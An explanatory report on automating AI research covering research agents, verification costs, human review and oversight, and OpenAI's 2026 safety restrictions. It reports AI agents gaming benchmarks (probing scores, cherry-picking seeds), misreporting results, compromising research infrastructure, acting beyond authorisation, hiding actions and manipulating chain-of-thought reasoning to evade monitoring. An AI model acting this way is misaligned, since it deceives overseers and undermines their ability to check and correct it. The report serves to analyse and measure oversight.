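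The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could help agents learn to do better research. But both papers were bad, so these rejections don't show that the reviewers could recognise a good one.

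The agents did well on honesty. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent noticed each time.

The sample is only two papers and five runs, including two pilot runs with the model's reasoning switched off. The fifth run used GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions and failed in similar ways. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some organisers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Nobody gave another human researcher six days to answer the same question, so it is unclear how far the agents fell short of a person.

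Agents that choose their own question can also produce work of limited interest. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly good enough for a workshop, but low on novelty and generality. These ratings are only suggestive, because nobody had compared the reviewers' standards with human decisions.

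### Research with a score

Agents have done much better on research problems where a computer can grade the answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. The researchers measured progress by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

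PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's answers, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

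Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran and analysed the experiments, and shared their findings.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the agents' lead. The researchers were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have fitted their methods to the test. Some agents cheated, either by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out the correct answers, or by repeating a training run with many random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score best. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks.

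The agents' findings did not always transfer to new problems. The agents had developed their methods on data about chat preferences, and Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and gained only half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they had not set the method up well enough.

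People still chose the problem, prepared the data, defined the score and gave each agent a different direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and progressed more slowly. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. They would leave well-specified problems to agents and have people work on vaguer, riskier ideas.

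The researchers are less sure that agents need good taste when choosing among ideas. The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so trying a wide range of ideas may work as well as choosing carefully. But each training run took less than two hours, and a company could not try ideas so freely if each one needed a large training run.

A reliable score does not guarantee large gains. In July 2026, METR published a test of six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. For each model, METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better investment only below that budget.

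To estimate what people can achieve, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They needed very roughly 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. Much of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then let each agent spend up to $10,000 on model use and chips.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The next table gives METR's results for the two strongest models under three assumptions about the cost of human progress.

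| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the speed-up worth keeping | about 60% | about 50% |

METR's central estimate is that $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster, well over twice the best agent's gain. If human progress is much more expensive than METR estimates, the agents would be competitive with humans even at that budget.

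The last row gives the verdict of the contest's maintainer, who would accept about 70% of these two models' ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer singled out one idea, a faster way of loading data, for praise. Others exploited the contest's exact finishing line, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached it. Such changes improve the score but are little use for training other models.

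The agents may therefore have led on weak supervision partly because people had put little effort into that version of the problem. On NanoGPT, by contrast, contestants had already spent two years finding the easier improvements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a similar pattern in tests of older models, where agents beat human experts when time was short but lost when both had more time.

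### How fields differ in the cost of checking

In mathematics and algorithm research, AI has begun to supply the main ideas as well as the proofs. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a linear-time deterministic algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. In December, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

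These results show that AI can sometimes exercise research judgement. To find the central idea of a difficult proof, an agent has to choose among many approaches and abandon those that lead nowhere, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did badly.

But mathematics makes the task easier in two ways. Both problems had been open for decades, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth solving. And a proof can be checked no matter how the agent found it, so failed attempts waste little more than computing time. People verified the spanning-tree algorithm themselves, but experts can usually check an idea much faster than they can come up with it.

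The results therefore support a narrower version of the claim, that unreliable judgement limits the automation of research mainly where checking takes a lot of work. Easy checking is not enough by itself, since computers could check proofs long before AI was capable enough to find ones like these.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, survey AI systems for research and find that the most clearly verified successes have an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a program that tests the answer. Physical experiments are usually less conclusive. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised questions about how it had identified them. Even in AI research, which is done entirely on computers, results are often harder to check than they need to be. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% had published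 code, but only 38% had the random seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run.

AI can produce ideas faster than people can test them when testing needs a laboratory. In a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

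A backlog of untested hypotheses would grow even faster if everything AI suggested were worth testing, so a growing backlog does not show that its hypotheses are bad. It does make good selection more valuable. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and 5% of those that AI suggests are correct. If the laboratory picks at random, it will confirm one every two months on average, whether AI suggests a hundred or ten thousand. If it selects better, so that 10% of its picks are correct, it will confirm one every month.

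Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, told Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, that the constraint is moving from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing by how plausible an idea is, how much the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Estimating these also requires judgement. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

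Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who also worked on the experiment with the two unpublished papers, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in November 2026. There is good evidence of a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how the answers would be scored. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. The newer model was therefore 8 times as efficient when both models knew the scoring method, and about 9.5 times as efficient when neither did.

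Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, and these tasks had a definite goal, even if the models could not see the score. It is unknown whether agents are improving as quickly on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models and more papers, which would test this more directly.

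## What human review costs and when it can be skipped

An agent that does a day's work in ten minutes saves much less than a day if someone then spends the afternoon checking the work. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how much less.

A task takes a person h hours, an agent succeeds at it with probability p, and checking the agent's result takes c hours. The check never misses a failure, and when it finds one, the person does the task by hand. The average task then takes c + (1−p)h hours of human time instead of h, so the speedup is

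h / (c + (1−p)h)

If an eight-hour task takes three hours to check, raising the agent's success rate from 90% to 99% increases the speedup only from 2.1x to 2.6x. Cutting the check to half an hour, with the success rate still at 90%, increases the speedup to 6.2x.

| Time to check | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 16 |
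| 6 minutes | 2.0 | 8.9 | 44 | 80 |

People spend time checking the agent's work and redoing its failures, and whichever takes longer matters more. When the agent fails half the time, redoing takes an average of four hours per task, so a more reliable agent helps a lot. At a 90% success rate, redoing averages only 48 minutes, and a three-hour check takes up most of the remaining time. With that check still required, even a perfect agent could make the work only 8/3, or about 2.7, times as fast, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

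Greater reliability would still have made OpenAI's agents much more useful in October 2026, when they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. At that success rate, delegating an eight-hour task and spending three hours checking the result would take slightly longer, on average, than doing the task by hand.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on office tasks from 44 occupations and considered a workflow in which an expert reviews the AI's draft and does the task by hand if the draft is not good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that the tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and review took 109. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as it would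 without AI. OpenAI's announced figure of about 100 times faster counts only the model's time.

GPT-5 is long out of date, but even a perfect model that was equally fast would speed up this workflow by a factor of only 3.6 unless review also became faster. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to compare pieces of work, so an ordinary review might be shorter. Teams can also shorten review by having the agent supply tests and sources, or by chaining several steps so that a person checks only the last result.

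### When skipping the check pays

The other way to save the three hours is not to check at all. Suppose an error that nobody catches costs L hours in total, including the time to redo the task. Skipping the check costs (1−p)L hours on average, and checking costs c + (1−p)h, so skipping pays only if

(1−p)(L − h) < c

If an uncaught error wastes 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, p must exceed about 99.6% for skipping review to save time over checking. At 99%, skipping review is no faster than doing everything by hand. Although 99 tasks in 100 take no human time, the one error brings the average to eight hours per task. At 99.9% the average falls to 48 minutes, a speedup of 10, compared with 2.7 if people keep checking. Once agents are good at producing the work, most of the remaining gain therefore has to come from faster checks or from trusting the work enough to skip them.

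How reliable an agent must be before its work can go unchecked depends on how much damage an error can do. If an uncaught error wastes 80 hours, 95.8% reliability is enough to skip the check, and if it wastes 16 hours, 62.5% is enough. A researcher can reasonably glance at a chart made for one meeting and move on, but she should check a data filter for the next big training run more carefully. Skipping a check is also harder to justify when the check is quicker. If the check takes half an hour and an error wastes 800 hours, the agent would have to be 99.94% reliable.

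A company also has to know that its agent is this reliable. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule: to be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, the company has to check about 3/q results and find no errors. For the 800-hour error, that means about 790 tasks. At three hours each, the checks would take 2,370 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Even an agent that was 99.7% reliable, which is good enough, would have only a 9% chance of completing 790 tasks without an error. Strictly, the company has to repeat the checks for each new model and each new kind of task. The checks are also useless if the agent behaves differently when nobody is checking.

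Trust takes much less work to establish when errors do less damage and a computer can look for them. Lijo had an AI model write 140 short financial briefs, and an automatic checker found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 2.1%. Fully reviewing a brief took the equivalent of 27 minutes, and an uncaught error wasted ten hours. Review was therefore worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong, so it could safely have stopped.

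Real checks can also miss errors. In Lijo's model of a reviewer, the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of looking would save less than a minute of later work. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with later, the reviewer stops when the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%. An AI that gets 2% of drafts wrong instead of 10% cuts the check from 12 minutes to 4, but just as many errors get through because the reviewer still stops at 0.85%. Better AI reduces the number of errors that get through only once it makes them so rarely that checking would take more time than it saves.

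Reviewers who trust an agent too much appear to be faster. In the same example, somebody who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses about 34 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Trusting the agent too little wastes less time, since overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which some consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model did it badly. Consultants working without GPT-4 took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26 minutes but were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The published data cannot show whether the consultants trusted the model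 too much or the stakes in the experiment were too low to make careful checking worthwhile.

### An economy with too few checkers

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the problem from one task to the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental work.) The paper divides work into measurable and non-measurable. Measurable work, however difficult, has a metric or recorded feedback that an agent can learn from. Non-measurable work includes telling agents what to aim for and judging their results where no metric captures what people want. People split their limited hours between doing measurable work, directing and checking agents, and practising their skills.

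In this theory every task has a cost of automation, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost of verification:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether a result is sound, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler catches some programming errors in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that a research strategy was bad. Waiting is expensive in the model because somebody remains responsible for the result until then.

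A firm can safely hand a task to AI agents if the agents do it more cheaply than people and checking their work costs less than the firm is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues call the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions the "verifiable share". The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of these anyway, because firms keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage.

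This could happen with the 800-hour error if the team that uses the agent would lose only 80 of those hours. If the agent is 97% reliable, skipping the check loses the team an average of 2.4 hours per task, while checking takes 3.2 hours, so the team skips it. The total loss then averages 24 hours per task, three times what the task would have taken by hand. The same can happen inside one company if one team ships the code and another has to find the bug. Catalini and colleagues propose making firms liable for more of the damage, which would make them willing to spend more on checking.

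They also expect expertise to decline, because people learn to judge work by doing it. In their model, if AI takes on half of an expert's hands-on work and no other practice replaces it, the expert's experience eventually halves. Each check then costs twice as much at the same wage.

Catalini and colleagues offer a theory without data, and its conclusions go further than its equations. They write that people's capacity to verify strictly caps the value agents create, but they combine measurable and non-measurable capacity with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which implies no ceiling. In the core model, the share of work that can be verified depends on the cost of each check, not on how many results are waiting. If half of all tasks are affordable to check, a firm could run ten times as many agents and still check half of what they do. The cap comes from a later, informal argument that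 checking hours cannot grow as fast as the agents' output. That argument is plausible, but it assumes that people have to do the checking.

### Which checks need a person

Catalini and colleagues make checking human partly by definition. Once a check becomes a fixed procedure, such as an automatic test of a program, they count it as execution, which machines can do. Only checks that nobody has automated still count as checking. Forecasts therefore depend on how fast checks move from people to machines. One reason they move, in the paper's theory, is that reviewers' corrections become training data. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI will create false confidence because both may have the same blind spots, but they assume the size of this effect rather than estimate it.

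In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete economics studies on four datasets, 100 times on its own and 100 times inside a system called HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research). In HLER, fixed programs, rather than code the model writes anew each time, prepare the data and run the statistics. A researcher must also approve the research question, the strategy for separating cause from correlation, and the decision to publish. Three experts who did not know which system had produced each study found critical failures in 72% of the studies the model did on its own and 16% of those it did inside HLER.

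Part of this difference arises because Zhu and colleagues did not count a flawed study as a failure if the researcher refused to publish it. Such a refusal protects readers but does not produce a finding. The quality of the research improved less than the headline figures suggest, since 35% of HLER studies still lacked a credible strategy for showing cause and effect, compared with 69% without HLER.

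Zhu and colleagues then ran 80 further studies on two of the datasets to separate the effect of the fixed programs from that of the human decisions. The table shows the share of studies that failed.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

On average, the fixed programs reduced failures by 30 percentage points and the human decisions reduced them by 20. Each cell covers 20 studies, so the difference between 20% and 35% is only three studies and could easily be chance. Still, the programs seem to have helped at least as much as the human decisions, and they take no reviewer time once written.

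The kinds of failure suggest where people are most useful. Of the 72 failures without HLER, 21 were mainly invented references or other fabrications. A computer can check whether a reference exists. Another 15 were mainly failures to separate cause from correlation, which are much harder to catch automatically. In one HLER study of whether a Chinese health insurance scheme reduced inflammation, an automatic test showed that the groups being compared were already following different trends before the scheme began. The AI played this down in its early drafts. The problem became more prominent in later rounds of review, but a person still had to decide that it was fatal, and the researcher refused to publish.

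The human decisions may also matter most on unfamiliar material. Without HLER, the model failed most often on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, a dataset that hardly appears in the medical literature. It failed in 88% of those studies without HLER and in 16% with it. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the researchers spent on their decisions, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the improvement was worth the time.

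### What happens to review as output grows

Anthropic predicts that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. If they cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. This had already started in ordinary programming by March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* called review a bottleneck after the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Its customers had the same problem, and their reviewers skimmed many code changes instead of reading them carefully.

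The amount of code Anthropic merged per person kept rising, to eight times its old level. Unless human reviewers also became eight times as fast, each line got less of their attention. Review can therefore fall behind without visibly slowing the work, and the resulting errors appear later.

Anthropic has responded by automating part of code review. The share of code changes that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with an AI reviewer, which counts against the assumption that people will keep doing the checking. But a person still has to approve each change, and in a test on past code, the AI reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind incidents on the company's website.

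In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. More reviewers or better tests would help with the volume, but they would not help if the work were too difficult for anyone to understand.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strain in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, which merged 54,000 to 162,000 code changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per line fell to 46% of the 2024 rate on changes with no trace of AI, and to 36% on changes with a trace. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, as they had before, but the share reviewed fell from about half to below 30% for accounts that submit changes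 in bulk with automated tools.

With nearly three times as much code, the total number of comments rises by about 30% if comments per line fall to 46% of the old rate, and stays about the same if they fall to 36%. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average over all changes, but the result is what one would expect if reviewers had at most a little more time than before and spread it over far more code.

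Comments per line may have fallen for reasons other than overwhelmed reviewers. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing, and the 1.8-fold increase in METR's early-2025 trial would alone cut comments per line to 55% of the old rate. Reviewers may also comment less because the code is better. The figures are therefore consistent with reviewers being overwhelmed, but they are not strong evidence of it. Open-source projects may also differ from AI companies.

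Some people inside the companies describe the same change. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said that he barely looked at raw code any more and that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of AI-driven research.

### Auditing what people understand

Someone can read every line of a change and approve it without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits", which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, pick a piece of work such as an experiment or a change to the training method, study it, and then call in the people responsible at short notice.

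In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, these people explain how the work was done, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to answer questions. At least one of them has to know the answers about each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

If the team fails, any release that depends on the work has to wait until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases.

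The auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1−f)ⁿ

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If f is 5%, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Both audit counts are far below the 790 checks needed to trust an agent with 800-hour errors, because finding a common problem is easier than showing that a rare one is absent. A company could afford the audits, but they would not justify skipping review, because people can understand a design well and still miss a bug in it.

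Using AI may weaken people's understanding of what they work on. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they weren't much faster on average. These developers were still learning the library, so the results may not apply to experts who already know their systems well.

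No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet. If one enforced them strictly, its agents could not get far ahead of what its staff understood. The company would then be choosing to let human understanding limit the pace of its research, even if the agents' work was excellent. A competitor without audits could move faster, which is why Bodkin and colleagues think binding outside rules would work best.

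### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure the oversight gap more directly than by counting comments. The gap is the shortfall between the oversight that research needs and the oversight that people achieve. Chan and colleagues distinguish both of these from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, working time and tools that a company could use. A company with enough capacity may still leave work unchecked to save money or meet a deadline. If research needs more oversight than the company has capacity for, the company must slow down, expand its capacity or accept unchecked work. If some capacity is idle, the company could close at least part of the gap by using it.

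The table lists five of their proposed measurements.

| Measurement | What a company would record | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research in a test | Capacity |
| Researcher time | Hours that people spend reviewing AI output | Oversight achieved |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research, and how serious they were | Demand |
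| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | Demand |
| Defect retrospectives | How many AI outputs had defects, how serious they were, and how closely people had reviewed them | The gap itself |

All of these can mislead. An agent told to sabotage a test environment may behave differently from one that sabotages real research on its own. The number of incidents may fall because agents misbehave less or because they hide their misbehaviour better. Review can take many hours because the reviewer is careful or because the code is confusing, and time-tracking software records the same hours whether the reviewer is thinking or bored.

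The defect retrospectives and the time records would be especially useful together because they would supply real values for the checking model. The time records give c, the defect rates give an estimate of 1−p, and the severity of missed defects gives an idea of L. Suppose 5% of outputs are still defective after a skim, but only 2% after a review that takes an hour longer. The extra hour prevents three defects per hundred outputs, so preventing each one takes about 33 hours. The longer review is worthwhile if the average defect does more damage than losing those 33 hours would.

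A simple comparison of past outputs could give the wrong answer, because people probably review risky work more closely. Closely reviewed work might then have as many defects as skimmed work, and careful review would seem useless. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which outputs get the extra hour of review.

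## How misbehaving agents and safety restrictions slow research

An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong files has made an ordinary error. If it understands the request but works around a restriction to complete it, the problem is misalignment. Both kinds of failure lower an agent's success rate, but that rate is a poor guide to whether people can leave a misaligned agent unsupervised.

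Misbehaving agents slow research partly because misbehaviour can do far more damage than a mistake, and so justifies more checking. By late October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If an uncaught failure wastes 200,000 hours of work instead of 800, a three-hour check on an eight-hour task is worthwhile until the agent is 99.9985% reliable.

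Misbehaviour can also stay hidden, because an agent can give a false account of its own work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Companies look for such behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the method was becoming less dependable. The newest models can manipulate their written reasoning, and sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

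Finally, copies of one model share its flaws, so they can fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each do one task a day, and each misbehaves on an average of one task in 1,000. If they fail independently, about one misbehaves every day, and staff soon learn what to look for. If they all respond to the same rare trigger, nothing goes wrong for nearly three years on average, and then all 1,000 misbehave at once. Shared flaws also weaken AI reviewers. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do.

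More capable agents make fewer ordinary errors, but they do not necessarily behave better. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on hard tasks than earlier models but fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorisation. These two results may be connected, because the persistence that helps an agent finish a long task can also lead it to bypass a restriction. Anthropic describes most of the unintended actions it reported in October as persistence of this kind, and is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around limits on their tools.

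### When to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent

People often delegate to others whose interests differ from theirs. An investor may use a financial adviser despite disliking the fees, because the adviser knows more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models when it makes sense to delegate to an AI. In the model, the decision depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its "reach", meaning the problems and options it has access to. The person has to weigh these together while uncertain about all of them.

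In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 points, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own she always opens it and gets 2 points on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values the box does not contain before he chooses. If he wants what Alice wants, he gets her 2.33 points on average, so she should let him decide. If instead he is equally likely to privately gain 4 points or lose 3 from opening the box, his misalignment takes away slightly more than the third of a point that his knowledge adds. Alice then gets only 1.92 points on average, so she should decide for herself.

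Delegation can become worthwhile when the agent has greater reach, meaning options that the person delegating lacks. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but she can choose only among gambles worth 0.67 points on average, while he can also choose two that never lose. He averages 1.90 points, so Alice would do better by delegating to him even if he kept one point each time. An agent has a similar advantage if it can run experiments overnight, when no researcher is available. But greater reach can also make delegation worse if it gives the agent access to something it could badly damage.

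Herrmann and colleagues compare the two choices using a score S = L − G, where L is the expected loss from wrong decisions and G is the expected gain from right ones. The person should delegate if the agent's score on the problems it would face is no higher than the person's score on the problems they would face. L includes gains missed by refusing a good gamble. This can distort the comparison when the person and the agent face different problems, because an agent with many good opportunities may miss some and still gain more overall. The average payoffs used above avoid this difficulty.

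Delegating every possible decision requires much more. If the agent has the same values as the person, she must trust its beliefs completely:

E[X | agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity she cares about and E is her own expectation. Whenever she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ from hers, she must also share its preferences between any two actions once she knows its beliefs and values. Otherwise their disagreement would change some decision, and she would do better to make that decision herself.

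Narrow delegation can be rational without such agreement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever rain is certain and 40% whenever it is certain to stay dry. Alice knows this, but without the forecast she thinks rain is 50% likely. If she has to decide in advance who will buy tickets that pay $1 when it rains, she should choose the forecaster. At 45 cents, the forecaster buys only on rainy days, while Alice would buy every day. The forecaster does at least as well as she would at every price. But if someone offers a 90-cent ticket that is valid only on days when the forecast is 60%, the forecaster will refuse it, although Alice knows it is certain to pay. She should therefore let the forecaster decide whether to buy the ordinary tickets, but not delegate every bet on the weather.

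A company can restrict what an agent is able to do, for example by letting it monitor training runs without giving it control of the budget or access to the internet. Suppose an agent saves eight hours per task, but once in 10,000 tasks it causes damage that takes 200,000 hours to repair. The damage averages 20 hours per task, so the company is better off without the agent. If a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, prevents 99% of the damage but slows the work so that the agent saves only six hours, the net gain is 5.8 hours per task and the agent becomes worth using.

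It is hard to confirm that the rate is as low as one in 10,000, because doing so would take about 30,000 tasks without an incident. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn whom to trust by delegating repeatedly and observing the results, but add that this helps less as the stakes rise. The model assumes that people and agents consistently maximise expected utility, which real AI systems may not do.

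### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how safety limits affect AI research. The company restricted its agents because of what they had done or might be able to do, not because they had become worse at research.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning, which companies use to train agents, rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The computing power used for this training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)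 that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, then an unreleased class of models, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI then restricted Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

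These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the chips before the August restriction, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. Researchers therefore still had other work for the chips. But work on Astra fell by more than half although the model was as capable as before, so safety requirements can limit work on a model when its capability does not. In this case greater capability caused the restriction, because a model that was worse at hacking would not have needed the more secure environments.

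OpenAI did not measure how much research progress it lost, which depends on how valuable the replacement work was. The table shows the loss in the value of that week's computing, assuming an hour of chip time on other models is worth a given fraction of an hour on Astra.

| Value of an hour on other models, relative to Astra | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 0% | 59% |

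If OpenAI had been dividing its chips well, it would have lost little by moving a few from Astra to other models, because the least useful Astra work would have stopped first. But a 59% cut probably also stopped work much more valuable than what replaced it. The true loss could therefore be well above 2%, but the allocation figures are not enough to estimate it more precisely.

The week before the restriction was also an unusual baseline. Astra's computing allocation had already fallen after 20 July, and OpenAI reports that most of the computing Astra used between then and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Some of the work that stopped in August may therefore have been safety testing rather than attempts to build a better model. The published percentages also leave out the earlier fall in computing, which may have slowed research further.

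Misbehaviour by agents prompted the July restrictions, whereas OpenAI imposed the August ones because of what Astra might be able to do. Such capabilities would have been a concern even if the model were well aligned, because someone could misuse it. The August data are therefore good evidence that a need for safeguards can slow research, but weaker evidence that misalignment in particular does.

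*OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (The Next Web) notes that these figures also show how little a restriction achieved inside a company that wanted it to work. Limiting one class of models moved most of the computing elsewhere. Such a limit could considerably delay the most capable models and still have little effect on the company's total research.

### A second pause and a shelved model

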